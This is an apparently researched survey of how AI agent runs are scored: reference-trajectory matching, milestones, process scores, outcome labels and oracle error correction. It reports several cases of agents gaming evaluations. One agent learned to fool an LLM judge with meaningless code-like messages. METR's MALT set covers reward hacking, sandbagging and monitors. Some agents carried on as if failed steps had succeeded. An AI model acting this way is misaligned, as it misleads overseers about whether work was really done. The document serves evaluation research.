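In the robot's basket example, three independent moves have no arrows between them, so all six possible orders pass. A single arrow is enough to require that the metal box come before the wooden one.

The count check also catches the double refund that most of the match rules missed. However, a repeated call doesn't always change anything. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) replays edited runs, some with a repeated write, to test whether the checkers of two other benchmarks detect the edits. It counts database changes instead of calls, so a repeat that the application rejects or ignores adds nothing to the count. In 33 runs that AppWorld's checker passed, the repeated call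 had not increased the number of changes. A verifier that counts calls could fail such a run even if the repeat did no harm.

Froger and colleagues tested the verifier on 450 runs that people had labelled by hand. As a baseline, they gave the same language model all of the agent's actions and all of the criteria and asked it for a verdict:

| | Agreement | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
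| ARE verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Precision is the share of passed runs that were good, and recall is the share of good runs that passed. The figures work out to about 140 good runs out of 450. On that estimate, the verifier gave one or two false passes and about seven false fails, whereas the judge alone gave about a hundred false passes. The judge's 72% agreement with the labels is only slightly better than the roughly 69% that would come from failing every run. The verifier also doesn't depend on one particular model for its text comparisons. With either Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7, agreement was 0.96 and recall 0.89.

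These numbers are very good, but they measure agreement with labels that record the verdict the verifier was expected to give, which is not quite the same as whether the user got what they wanted. The verifier treats no two writes as equivalent. If the reference sends a message through the Chats app and the agent sends it through Messages, the run fails, even if the user would have been equally happy. The objection that a task can have several correct paths therefore applies to writes as well. Gaia2's designers deal with this by choosing tasks that, according to *ARE* (2025), the paper that introduced the platform, each have a unique set of writes that solves them. Yao and colleagues did much the same for τ-bench by writing tasks with only one possible final database.

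The judged text comparison was the weak point when Froger and colleagues used the verifier to train an agent. In tasks where the only write was a message to the user, the agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code-like strings. These contained no useful answer, but their complexity led the judge to accept them. An extra check on message style stopped this.

### Milestones and forbidden events

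*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), which Apple researchers published in August 2024, about a year before ARE, lets the evaluator constrain any part of the run. It defines milestones, which are events that must happen, and minefields, which are events that must not.

In one task the user wants to send a text message, but the phone's cellular service is off. The task has four milestones:

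- The cellular setting changes to on.
- The agent searches the contacts with the right arguments, before or after the setting changes.
- The agent calls the messaging tool with the right arguments, after both of these.
- The message database then contains a message with exactly the right number and roughly the right text.

To score a run, the evaluator assigns each milestone $v_i$ to a moment in the run, $s_{f(i)}$, and measures from 0 to 1 how well the two match. Among all assignments $f$ that respect the required order, it keeps the one with the highest average over the $m$ milestones:

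$$\text{score}_{M+} = \max_{f}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{sim}\big(v_i, s_{f(i)}\big)$$

Each similarity is the geometric mean of the scores for several fields. If the phone number is right (1) and the text scores 0.64, the last milestone gets $\sqrt{1 \times 0.64} = 0.8$, and a run that fully meets the other three milestones scores 0.95. If the phone number is wrong, the last milestone gets 0 however good the text is.

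Minefields use the same formula, and any match at all cancels the whole score:

$$\text{score} = \text{score}_{M+} \times \mathbb{1}\left[\text{score}_{M-} = 0\right]$$

The last factor is 1 if no forbidden event occurred and 0 otherwise. Lu and colleagues use minefields mainly for tasks that the agent can't complete. In one such task, the agent has no way to find out the current time, so if it calls the tool that computes time differences, it has made up an argument.

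A reference that forbids certain actions can let an agent score well by doing nothing, as subset matching can. Mistral-7B, a small model, scored 76.8 on the impossible tasks, the best of the 13 models tested, but only 29.8 overall. GPT-4o had the best overall score, 73.0, but scored only 42.0 on the impossible tasks. Mistral often failed to notice that it should call a tool, and wrote code for the user instead. Lu and colleagues say that high scores from such weak models on these tasks should not count as a positive outcome.

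Milestones can also exclude valid strategies. In the texting task, an agent could find the phone number in an old message and never search the contacts. It would send the right text to the right person but miss one of the four milestones and score 0.75. Lu and colleagues reduced this problem by giving each domain one search tool that covers every field, so there is usually only one place to look something up.

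Writing the milestones took a lot of work. One expert wrote the scenarios, another tried to complete them in the agent's place, and at least four rounds of tests with models followed. Lu and colleagues say this work is an obstacle to building larger sets of tasks.

### Runs that no reference contains

Two more runs at the refund desk show how each design treats a correct strategy that its author didn't foresee:

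- Run G: E R Y. The customer has already given the order number, so the agent checks eligibility straight away, refunds €80 and replies.
- Run H: C L P E R R Y. The agent pays the €80 in two instalments of €40.

For the ARE method, the required writes are one refund of €80 and then a reply, since ARE treats messages to the user as writes. For the ToolSandbox method, the milestones are E, then a refund of €80, then the reply, with a second refund on the same order as a minefield and a pass mark of 1. Wrong verdicts are in bold:

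| Run | Correct verdict | Merged, two examples | Merged, three examples | Required writes | Milestones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no check | fail | fail | **pass** | **pass** | fail |
| B: clumsy | pass | **fail** | pass | pass | pass |
| D: no refund | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| F: late check | fail | fail | **pass** | **pass** | fail |
| €80 paid twice | fail | **pass** | **pass** | fail | fail |
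| G: short | pass | **fail** | pass | pass | pass |
| H: two instalments | pass | pass | pass | **fail** | **fail** |

The two columns for merged runs show the trade-off most clearly. The reference learned from three examples accepts every run that the one learned from two accepts, plus the good runs B and G and the bad runs A and F. Widening any reference without adding knowledge of what is wrong can never reduce false passes or increase false fails. How wide to make the reference depends on which error is worse. A developer who reads every failed test by hand might prefer a wide reference, while a bank would rather investigate some harmless payments than miss a bad one.

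Comparing writes produces different errors because it is loose about reads and strict about writes. Run G passes because it differs only in its reads. Run H fails even though the customer receives the right sum, just as a message sent through the wrong app fails in Gaia2. Run H passes against the reference learned from three examples, but only because that reference ignores amounts and repeats. For the same reason, a run in which the agent pays €80 twice also passes.

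The milestones work best here, mostly because whoever wrote them knew that E must come before R. In-order matching against the two-call reference E R worked nearly as well. Without a pass mark, the milestones' advantage is also smaller than it looks, because runs A, D and F each score 0.67, so skipping the check lowers the score as much as never paying the refund. To fail any run that skips the check, the evaluator could use another ToolSandbox feature, which tests whether a database changed between two events, or write a rule check over the log.

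### From trajectories to outcomes

The fewer details of a run a reference keeps, the closer it comes to checking the run's outcome. An exact match constrains every call. Merged graphs drop whatever varied between the good runs, and milestones keep only selected events, some of which are conditions on a database rather than actions. The ARE verifier keeps only the writes. *ARE* describes this as equivalent to comparing the environment's actual state with the correct one after every write, whereas τ-bench compares the two states once, at the end.

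Trajectory scores and outcome measures are therefore the two ends of a range. ARE falls between them and has practical advantages over both. Because the required writes don't depend on how an agent finds its information, Gaia2 can inject tool errors or replace apps with other agents and still use the same annotations. The verifier can also distinguish an agent that puts a calendar event in the wrong place and then corrects it from one that gets it right the first time. A comparison of final states would treat both as successes.

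At the refund desk, though, the ARE verifier agrees with the final database check on runs A, B, D and F. It passes run A, where the agent skipped the eligibility check (E), because that check is a read. If the shop's software stored a record of every eligibility check, E would be a write, and both methods would catch run A. Only the ARE verifier would also catch run F, which creates the same records as a correct run but in the wrong order.

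## Whether trajectory scores track success

If a trajectory score tracks success, runs that succeed should usually score higher than runs that fail. Checking this requires many runs with outcome labels that don't depend on the score. Coding agents are convenient for this because test suites can label their runs automatically. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects, the agent edits the code, and its run passes if a set of tests then succeeds.

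Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, collected 2,614 runs on 60 of these bugs from eight models, all using the same agent software, OpenHands. Their system, AgentLens, merges passing runs into a reference graph, starting from a prefix tree acceptor as Sharma and colleagues do. They kept only tasks with at least five passing runs, which left 47 tasks and 1,815 runs (1,136 passed and 679 failed). The reference for a run never includes that run.

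### How AgentLens scores a run

AgentLens first labels each step as exploration (reading and searching), implementation (editing source files), verification (running tests) or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). The labels depend on context, so reading a file can count as exploration before the agent edits it and as verification afterwards. Five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 steps and reached a consensus on 192 of them. AgentLens matched the consensus on 93.8% of those 192 steps.

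Four signals then make up a score from 0 to 100:

| Signal | What raises it | Weight | AUROC alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| structural alignment | visiting the reference's steps in roughly the right order | 0.20 | 0.710 |
| set coverage | visiting many of the reference's steps, in any order | 0.15 | 0.718 |
| coherence | moving forward from exploring to editing to testing | 0.30 | 0.728 |
| temporal profile | having a similar mix of stages to the reference in the early, middle and late thirds of the run | 0.35 | 0.653 |
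| combined | | 1.00 | 0.766 |

Coherence is the only signal that needs no reference. Leaving out a tiny constant, its formula is

$$\Phi_{\text{coh}} = \frac{F}{F+B}\left(1-\frac{r}{T}\right)$$

where $F$ counts forward moves between stages, $B$ backward moves, $r$ blind retries and $T$ all transitions. An agent that explores, edits and tests scores 1. If the test fails and the agent investigates again, edits again and tests again, it has made four forward moves and one backward move, and it scores 0.8. The formula therefore penalises an agent for responding sensibly to a failed test.

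A passing run has a higher combined score than a failing one about three times in four. With a cutoff, the score classifies 72.0% of the runs correctly, compared with 62.6% for calling every run a pass. Sahoo and colleagues also report that only the combined score separates passing from failing runs significantly (p = 0.0017). With 1,815 runs, even the single signals should be highly significant, so the test presumably used far fewer data points, and its result deserves little weight.

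A simpler method predicted success slightly better than AgentLens, with an AUROC of 0.805. It compares a run with individual passing runs of the same task, without merging them into a graph, and keeps the best match. Sahoo and colleagues prefer the graph because it shows where a run left the known solutions, whereas the simpler method returns only a similarity score. That is a good reason to use AgentLens for diagnosis.

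### Lucky passes

AgentLens also sorts the passing runs by quality into 229 ideal runs, 785 solid runs and 122 "lucky passes" (10.7% of the total). Sahoo and colleagues describe a lucky pass as a correct patch that the agent reached through a weak process, such as blind retries or skipping verification.

This sorting uses a second score with different components. A run can earn 25 points for coverage of the reference, 25 for coherence, 18 for including the reference's stages, 12 for having them in a similar order, 10 for structural alignment and 10 for passing. A passing run with fewer than 47 points counts as lucky. Because 65 of the 100 points depend on resemblance to the reference, a perfectly coherent run that fixed the bug in a completely different way would score 35 and count as lucky.

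The cutoff of 47 comes from a pilot study of 278 other runs. Sahoo and colleagues tried weights for the combined score in steps of 0.05 and kept those that best predicted pass or fail. The cutoff that best separated passing from failing runs was 46.4. They rounded it up to 47 and applied it to the quality score, which is on a different scale. Even on the combined score, a passing run below the cutoff is a prediction error. A predictor with an AUROC of 0.766 makes many such errors, so calling the run lucky requires evidence beyond the score.

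A program sorted the 122 lucky passes into five categories:

| Category | Runs | Mean steps | Explanation by Sahoo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| brute force | 42 | 35.6 | the agent retried until something worked |
| incomplete implementation | 41 | 12.1 | the tests did not cover the missing part of the fix |
| minimal and unverified | 19 | 3.2 | the agent was overconfident and ran no tests |
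| divergent but valid | 15 | 15.5 | the task has several good solutions |
| excessive exploration | 5 | 50.4 | the agent did not know when to stop |

The 15 divergent runs are false alarms by this account. In one of them, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug in the documentation tool Sphinx, fixed it, confirmed the fix and ran a further test. The run scored 37 because it covered only 11.3% of the reference.

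The 41 incomplete implementations are not clearly lucky either. The program assigned runs to this category because they shared few editing steps with the reference, and nobody labelled the patches by hand. If the fixes are partial, the tests passed them wrongly and need improving, but if they are complete, these runs are valid alternatives too. Excluding these two categories leaves 66 lucky passes, or 5.8% of the passing runs.

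Some of the passes also look suspicious. One bug in the Python library Requests accounts for 16 of the 122. In one of those runs, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce the bug but, according to the case study, never edited the source file. In another, GPT-4.1 spent 34 steps reading and searching without making an edit. An agent can't fix a bug without changing any code, so either AgentLens missed an edit or the outcome label is wrong.

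The brute-force runs and the five with excessive exploration were wasteful. GPT-4.1 used 2.62 million tokens on a one-line fix in Django and spent its last 57 steps exploring after the tests had passed. But a token count shows this without a reference run. Most kinds of waste are also more common in the ideal runs. Regression loops, for example, occur in 47.6% of ideal runs and 18.0% of lucky ones. Blind retries are about equally common in both, but waste 11.4 steps at a time in the lucky runs and 2.7 in the ideal ones.

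The label is most justified for the 19 runs in which the agent found a fix in a few steps and stopped without testing it. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of them. Most programmers would object to skipping the test even when the fix is right. A simple rule that checks whether the agent ran any test after its last edit would catch these runs more directly than a quality score.

### Model rankings

Sahoo and colleagues rank the eight models by the average quality of their passing runs and compare this with their pass rates:

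| Model | Rank by pass rate | Rank by quality | Lucky share of passes | Pass rate | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5% | 87.9% | 66.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.0% | 86.8% | 67.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6 | 18.7% | 77.3% | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 4 | 7 | 19.4% | 64.6% | 56.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 8 | 23.2% | 59.9% | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 6 | 5 | 15.3% | 45.9% | 58.3 |
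| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 4 | 7.6% | 42.9% | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 3 | 4.1% | 34.9% | 63.4 |

No model has the same position in both rankings. The rankings put 15 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order, and two unrelated rankings would do so for about 14.

GPT-4o's rise from last place to third could be an artefact. It passes only about a third of its runs, and these might look unusually clean if they are mostly on easy tasks. Sahoo and colleagues tested this by repeating the comparison on the 22 tasks that all eight models had solved at least once, and the quality ranking did not change. Across all 47 tasks, a task's failure rate did not correlate with the quality of its passing runs. When they included failed runs in the average, GPT-4o came fourth, or third without the bonus for passing.

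They also checked whether models benefit from having their own runs in the reference. Excluding all runs by the scored model lowered seven of the eight scores, by about two points on average, and left GPT-4o third. This check doesn't account for similarities between closely related models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 supply 35% of the passing runs, and if they work in similar ways, each could gain from the other's runs. That might help explain why they lead the ranking, but not why GPT-4o does so well.

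The ranking therefore seems fairly stable, and easy tasks are not the main explanation for it. But every check uses the same quality score, so none shows whether the models near the top work better or just more like the reference.

### How far a trajectory determines the outcome

A score can't predict success well if the trajectory contains little information about it. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) measured how much information trajectories contain about success. They ran three models on τ²-bench, the function-calling benchmark BFCLv3 and AgentClinic, in which an agent plays a doctor who interviews a simulated patient, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. They kept only tasks that a model sometimes passed and sometimes failed, with 50 runs of each. They compared runs of the same task by the same model, so differences in task difficulty could not help predict success.

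Researchers turned every action and response into an embedding, trained simple classifiers on about 33 labelled runs of a task and predicted the outcomes of the rest. The best classifier had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93 on τ²-bench, 0.86 to 0.95 on BFCLv3 and 0.77 to 0.85 on AgentClinic, depending on the model. The τ²-bench and most of the BFCLv3 results are well above AgentLens's 0.766, but these classifiers had the advantage of learning from failed runs as well as passing ones.

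The order of the steps mattered less than most match rules imply. On τ²-bench, a classifier given only the kinds of step that had occurred did about as well as one also given the pairs of consecutive steps. The classifiers also learned patterns specific to the domain. Gill and colleagues trained a neural network, Precog-RM, to use a few labelled examples to recognise successful runs on new tasks. It worked on new tasks from a familiar benchmark, but on an unfamiliar one it did no better than the same network with random weights.

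Outcomes were hardest to predict on AgentClinic, partly because the same interview can lead to different diagnoses. To measure this, Gill and colleagues took ten runs of each of 20 cases per model and removed the final turn, in which the agent gives its diagnosis. They had the same model write that turn ten times for each run, producing 2,000 diagnoses per model. If the interview and test results determine the outcome, the ten diagnoses for a run should be all correct or all wrong.

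| Model | All ten right or all ten wrong | Between 20% and 80% right | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 28% | 0.918 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 61% | 17% | 0.948 |
| GPT-5-mini | 40% | 34% | 0.887 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 95% | 3% | 0.994 |

The last column is the AUROC of an ideal score, one equal to each interview's true chance of leading to a correct diagnosis. For example, if one interview has a 90% chance and another has 50%, the probability that the first succeeds and the second fails is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the probability of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. When exactly one of them succeeds, the ideal score ranks the pair correctly in 0.45/0.50 of cases, so its AUROC for this pair is 0.9. The ceilings in the table are probably a little too high, because each chance is estimated from only ten diagnoses and the calculation treats noise in those estimates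 as real differences between interviews.

These ceilings apply only to AgentClinic scores computed without the diagnosis. A score that used the diagnosis could do better, but computing it would require knowing whether the diagnosis was right, which is what the outcome label records. In the other two benchmarks, the state of the environment determines success, without a final judgment in between. The ceiling also depends on the model, since GPT-5.6-Terra nearly always reached the same verdict from the same interview.

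AgentClinic is hard to predict partly because of chance and partly because the models could often reach the diagnosis from their medical knowledge, so a score that rewarded careful testing would have been a weak indicator of success. In 62% to 83% of cases, depending on the model, Gill and colleagues found no confirmed drop in accuracy when the agent could not order any tests. Even after the researchers left these cases out of their main comparison, the AUROC stayed well below the ceilings.

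### Plausible calls and wrong records

Business software allows a more direct comparison between tool calls and their effects. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built ThinkingBox, a test environment with 507 workflows, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. They ran each model 20 times on every workflow and compared the final database with the single correct state. For 30 workflows, an LLM judge also checked the agent's reply. They conclude that many failed runs end cleanly after valid write actions, so neither the calls nor the reply reliably shows whether the work was done.

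The paper's breakdown of the failures qualifies this. On average across 14 models, only 10.3% of failed runs were mainly "wrong state updates", where a write succeeded but left the wrong result, such as by changing the wrong record. The largest group, 79.9%, were tool-usage errors, where the agent did not recover from an error or a failed lookup and sometimes continued as if that step had worked. Each failed run was put in only one category, so some runs counted as tool-usage errors may also have left wrong records.

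Wrong state updates were also much more common in some models. They made up 27.8% of failures for o3-pro, which failed about four runs in five, so roughly 22% of all its runs ended this way. For Claude Opus 5, the most successful model, the figure was below 1%. A score based only on tool names would miss these errors. Most of the other failures leave visible signs, such as an error message the agent ignored, which may be why Gill and colleagues could predict outcomes so well on similar tasks in τ²-bench.

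A single pass is weak evidence that an agent will pass the same workflow again. Across 20 runs of each workflow, Claude Opus 5 succeeded 66.50% of the time, but it succeeded all 20 times on only 47.53% of the workflows. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89.35% of the workflows and every time on only 10.93%.

### Redundancy and disagreement

If a trajectory score matched the outcome label on every run, an evaluator who already had the labels would learn nothing from it. If the score and label differ on some runs, either may be wrong, or they may measure different things. The evaluator can't tell from the disagreement alone which explanation is correct.

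AgentLens faces both sides of this dilemma. Sahoo and colleagues call the score's agreement with pass and fail labels a sanity check, and say their system is valuable for the runs where the score and label differ. But those runs count as errors in the AUROC of 0.766, so that figure can't be evidence that the score is right about them. In the refund example, an evaluator can justify failing run A despite its correct refund because the policy requires an eligibility check before payment, but there is no comparable policy for how an agent must fix a bug.

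A score that adds no information beyond the label can still be useful if it is available earlier or takes fewer resources to produce. Gill and colleagues used Precog-RM to stop runs early while training a small model on τ²-bench's retail tasks. When the predictor was confident enough, they ended the run and used the predicted outcome as the reward, so the score only needed to agree with the label. One configuration saved 47.3% of the training compute and produced a final success rate of 31.9%, compared with 35.0% for ordinary training and 20.8% before training. A more cautious configuration saved 10.1% with no measurable loss.

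### Process quality as a separate construct

Defenders of process scores can reply that a score need not agree with the outcome because it measures something else. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, argue that process quality is a construct in its own right. Their benchmark has 320 office, legal, travel and other tasks, and they tested 21 models in more than 16,000 runs. They use no reference run. An LLM judge rates every turn for goal alignment $g$, efficiency $e$, use of information $i$ and verification of results $v$, following criteria written for the task. The score for a turn is

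$$s = g\,(0.4\,e + 0.4\,i + 0.2\,v)$$

and the process score is the average over all turns. It has a correlation of 0.466 with task success. A correlation of this size fits the idea of two related but distinct qualities, but it would also result from measuring a single quality badly. Random disagreement between judges is probably not the main cause, since four different models gave scores with an average correlation of 0.81. They could still share the same errors.

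Wu and colleagues count a run as a reliable pass only if its process score is at least 0.60, and report that this filters out 21.2% as lucky passes. That threshold is close to the best model's mean process score on the text-only tasks, 0.670. In one example, an agent searching for the dimensions of a "fish bag" opened an irrelevant page, recovered and gave the correct, checked answer in six turns. The bad turn scored 0.066 and lowered the run's average to 0.662. One more turn like it would have lowered the average to 0.58, and the run would have counted as a lucky pass.

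Better evidence would show that a process score predicts something that the evaluator cares about and doesn't already know. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, tested this with 1,255 runs in which agents wrote tests for bugs that nobody had fixed yet. A developer could see whether the new test ran and failed on the faulty code. The researchers also had a hidden outcome, which required the test to pass once they applied the real fix, give the same result again and still fail after an unrelated change. Only 208 runs met it. They measured the value of a process score as

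$$\Delta(S) = m(E \mid T, C, S) - m(E \mid T, C)$$

where $E$ is the hidden outcome, $T$ the visible result, $C$ the cost of the run, $S$ the process score and $m$ the AUROC of the prediction.

Four LLM judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters added at most 0.023, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A judge with 32 billion parameters added 0.050, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 0.081. This gain fell to 0.020 once the prediction included eight simple measures of the agent's behaviour, such as how many files it read and how often it ran tests. The agents and judges were all small by current standards, so a stronger judge might well add more.

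So a trajectory can contain information about success that the visible result and the cost do not. But the hidden outcome is a stricter test of whether the work was good, so this evidence mainly supports using process scores to catch false passes. It doesn't show that process quality matters when the outcome really is correct.

A training experiment by Wu and colleagues is the best evidence here that successful runs differ in a way that matters. They collected about 20,000 runs from other benchmarks and trained three models on 5,000 successful runs each, chosen either at random or for their high process scores. Selecting by process score rather than at random raised the average task score from 0.326 to 0.410 for the smallest model, from 0.479 to 0.569 for the middle one and from 0.551 to 0.637 for the largest. The task score doesn't include the process score, so the gain isn't circular. *Quality,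 Not Just Outcome* (2026) cites a similar finding that selecting runs by process made training browser agents more efficient. However, the selected runs in ClawTrack may also have differed in length, source or the model that produced them, and a stricter experiment would match the two groups on these features.

Calling a pass "lucky" also implies that the agent would probably fail if it tried again, which evaluators can test. Wu and colleagues ran each task three times, but their published measure of consistency requires a high process score on every run, so it can't show whether high scores predict repeated success. A design like ThinkingBox's, with 20 runs and a separate outcome check, could show this. Sahoo and colleagues have released the AgentLens data, which contain about five runs per model and task, so evaluators can already do a rough version of the test. If the label is right, a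 model that got a lucky pass on a task should fail its other attempts at that task more often than a model that got an ideal pass.

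## How outcomes are labelled, and how the labels go wrong

When a trajectory score disagrees with an outcome label, the label may be wrong. Evaluators usually get their labels by running hidden tests, comparing the final database with a correct one, planting a fault whose solution they know, or asking people.

### Hidden tests

Early evaluations of generated code compared its text with a reference, often using BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts the short word sequences two texts share. Suppose the refund desk needs a function whose reference version ends in `return price - fee`. A version ending in `return price + fee` matches nearly all of the reference but refunds too much, while a correct version with different variable names may match very little. Edit similarity has the same weakness when used to compare tool calls.

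In 2021 OpenAI released HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and judged programs by running unit tests, which call the code with known inputs and check the results. Its developers found that incorrect programs often had higher BLEU scores, which measure textual overlap with a reference solution, than correct ones. SWE-bench later used tests to judge changes to whole software projects. The agent doesn't see the tests. After it finishes, the evaluator applies its patch to an isolated copy of the project and runs the tests the project's developers wrote for their own fix, along with older tests that must still pass.

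Good tests take much more effort to write than to run. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) notes that the developers of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer-use tasks, reported spending twice as much effort per task on the evaluator as on the task. SWE-bench avoids most of this work by taking tests from project histories, but the projects' developers wrote the tests for each task to check one particular fix.

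### Comparing the final database

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, describes how τ-bench's oracle compares the agent's final database with the correct one:

1. When the conversation ends, the oracle computes a hash of the agent's database, a short code that changes if any record changes.
2. It resets the database to its starting state and executes the annotated actions.
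3. It computes the hash of the resulting database, often called the gold state, and compares the two hashes.
4. It searches the agent's messages for any text that the customer needed, such as an amount.

Both checks must succeed. Because the hash covers every record, comparing hashes also catches changes that nobody asked for. The text search is much cruder. Chen found that it accepts a required number when it appears inside a longer one, so a refund desk reply promising €800 would pass a search for "80".

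*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the database comparison and the text search and adds three checks. The first tests particular conditions in the final state, such as whether a phone has service. The second tests whether a plain-language statement about the conversation is true, for example that the agent diagnosed the cause of the problem. The third requires every call in the annotated solution to appear somewhere in the run. This is effectively ADK's any-order rule, so a τ²-Bench success label can depend partly on resemblance to a reference. Each task specifies which of the five checks apply.

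Once somebody has written a task, these checks can score any number of runs without human help. But a language model plays the customer, and its mistakes can count against the agent. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customer made errors in 40% of conversations in τ-bench's retail tasks, including critical errors in 12%. In their new telecom tasks, where the software limits what the customer can do, the figures were 16% and 6%.

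### Planted faults

The telecom tasks also use a different source of labels. The software first introduces a fault, for instance by switching on airplane mode on the customer's phone. Each fault comes with the calls that would repair it and a test of whether the repair worked, in this case whether the phone is connected. The agent can use any repair that passes the test.

Barres and colleagues combined faults from 15 groups into 2,285 tasks and selected 114 for the benchmark. Before accepting a task, they checked automatically that its test fails until the whole solution has been carried out and then passes. This rules out tasks that are already solved at the start and tasks whose solution doesn't work.

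Planting faults makes outcomes easy to label, but the labels cover only what the designers thought of. The telecom tasks also use no database comparison, so an agent that reconnects the phone but also changes the customer's plan could still pass.

Evaluators can also plant a fault in a run, as Mohammadi did by editing one error into each copy of a correct refund-desk run. The label is then certain, but the edited run may not resemble anything a real agent would do. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of detecting agent failures, therefore requires synthetic faults to meet an admissibility standard before they count as evidence. It also records how each label was made.

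### Human annotation and labelled sets of runs

Some outcomes cannot be labelled by a program. METR (2025), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, wanted to know whether its automated monitors could detect agents that undermine an evaluation. It was most concerned about reward hacking, where an agent raises its score without doing the intended task, and sandbagging, where it deliberately performs badly. METR had no labelled runs to check the monitors against, so it built MALT, a dataset of 10,919 runs by 21 models on 403 software and research tasks.

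| Group | Size | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| unprompted reward hacking | 103 | search, then human review |
| other unprompted behaviours, such as giving up early | 81 | search, then human review |
| prompted misbehaviour, mostly sandbagging | 1,505 | instructions to the model, then human review |
| reviewed benign runs | 1,014 | human review |
| presumed benign runs | 8,229 | no sign of misbehaviour, no review |

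(Some runs have several labels, so the groups add up to slightly more than the total.)

Contractors and METR staff reviewed 2,690 of the runs. METR estimates that 6% of the unreviewed runs, or about 490, are labelled wrongly, which is far more than all the unprompted examples of misbehaviour. A monitor that flags a presumed benign run could therefore be right, and METR reports its monitoring results only on reviewed runs. The prompted runs have reliable labels, but their misbehaviour may be unrealistically obvious, since METR instructed the models to misbehave. METR used another model to remove mentions of those instructions from the agents' written reasoning.

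Other labelled sets concentrate on failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audits 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, most of them from AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs. The auditors first sorted the runs into four cases: the agent had really failed, the evaluator had missed a valid solution, the task was broken, or there was too little evidence to tell. An ordinary failure label doesn't distinguish between these cases. Because every run in the sample had been scored as a failure, the audit can find false fails but no false passes.

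Human labels are expensive, and people often disagree about them, as Im's two annotators did about policy compliance. For *Benchmark Factory* (2026), which describes a system for building coding benchmarks, engineers reviewed 58 verdicts by the system's automatic grader. They rated 40 as correct, 13 as arguable and 5 as wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader failed a solution that should have passed, on a task whose description left out details of the expected solution. The grader's error rate ranges from 9%, if all the arguable verdicts count as correct, to 31%, if they all count as wrong.

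### What labels add

An evaluator needs labels to find out how often any other measure is wrong. Froger and colleagues used labels this way to check the ARE verifier. Similarity to a reference run can't replace these labels, because the similarity score is often the measure being tested.

Labels can also show how common success or failure is (the base rate) if the labelled runs are a representative sample. METR warns that MALT doesn't meet this condition. It found many of the reward-hacking runs by searching for unusual scores and suspicious words, so their share of the dataset is a poor measure of how often models cheat. By contrast, *SALUS* (2026) uses a random sample to estimate how many tasks are faulty in BIRD, a benchmark where models turn questions into database queries. Researchers reviewed 200 of its 1,534 development tasks and found errors in 68. The estimate for the whole development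 set is therefore 34%, with a 95% margin of error of roughly seven percentage points.

Finally, a label is a claim about the world, so it can be false. For example, anyone with access to the payment records can check the label "customer received €80". Run A's edit similarity of 0.83 is calculated only from two lists of calls, so no fact about the customer or the shop could refute it.

### Correcting for an imperfect oracle

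If an evaluator knows an oracle's error rates, it can estimate the true success rate from the observed one. Success is now the thing to detect, so the names swap: sensitivity is the share of good runs that pass, and specificity is the share of bad runs that fail. If the true success rate is $p$, the runs that pass are the good ones the oracle accepts and the bad ones it misses:

$$\text{observed} = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)(1-\text{specificity})$$

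Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Epidemiologists use the Rogan–Gladen estimator to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and the same formula can correct an agent's pass rate for the oracle's errors. Suppose an agent passes 70% of its runs, and the oracle passes 95% of good runs (its sensitivity) and fails 80% of bad ones (its specificity). The true success rate is (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.50/0.75, or about 0.67. Out of 1,000 runs, about 667 are good, and 633 of these pass. Another 67 of the 333 bad runs also pass, which makes 700.

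The correction is small here because the 67 false passes and 33 false fails partly cancel out. If the same oracle passes 30% of a weaker agent's runs, the corrected rate is only 13%, because most of those passes are false. The correction also widens the margin of error, since dividing by 0.75 turns three points into four, even if the sensitivity and specificity are known exactly.

A labelling method's measured accuracy may not carry over from one set of runs to another. Chen compared an automatic rule for detecting stalled agents with a language model's verdicts on 106 stalled runs and 106 matched controls. Sensitivity and specificity were both 98.1%, but Chen warns that these figures apply only to that selected sample and don't transfer to a population where stalling is rarer or more common. Such a population may contain a different mix of clear and borderline cases.

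The oracle's error rates can also differ between agents. If it wrongly accepts one agent's failures more often than another's, both the ranking and the corrected rates can be wrong. Using the same sensitivity and specificity for every agent can't fix the ranking, because a higher observed rate always gives a higher corrected one.

### A contaminated database

Chen's audit of τ-bench shows how large this problem can be. Chen ran four agents on 30 retail tasks with six models playing the customer, in two languages and with three repetitions, making 4,320 runs in total. In step 2 of scoring, the oracle resets the database and executes the reference solution, but the version Chen used never restored the agent's database afterwards.

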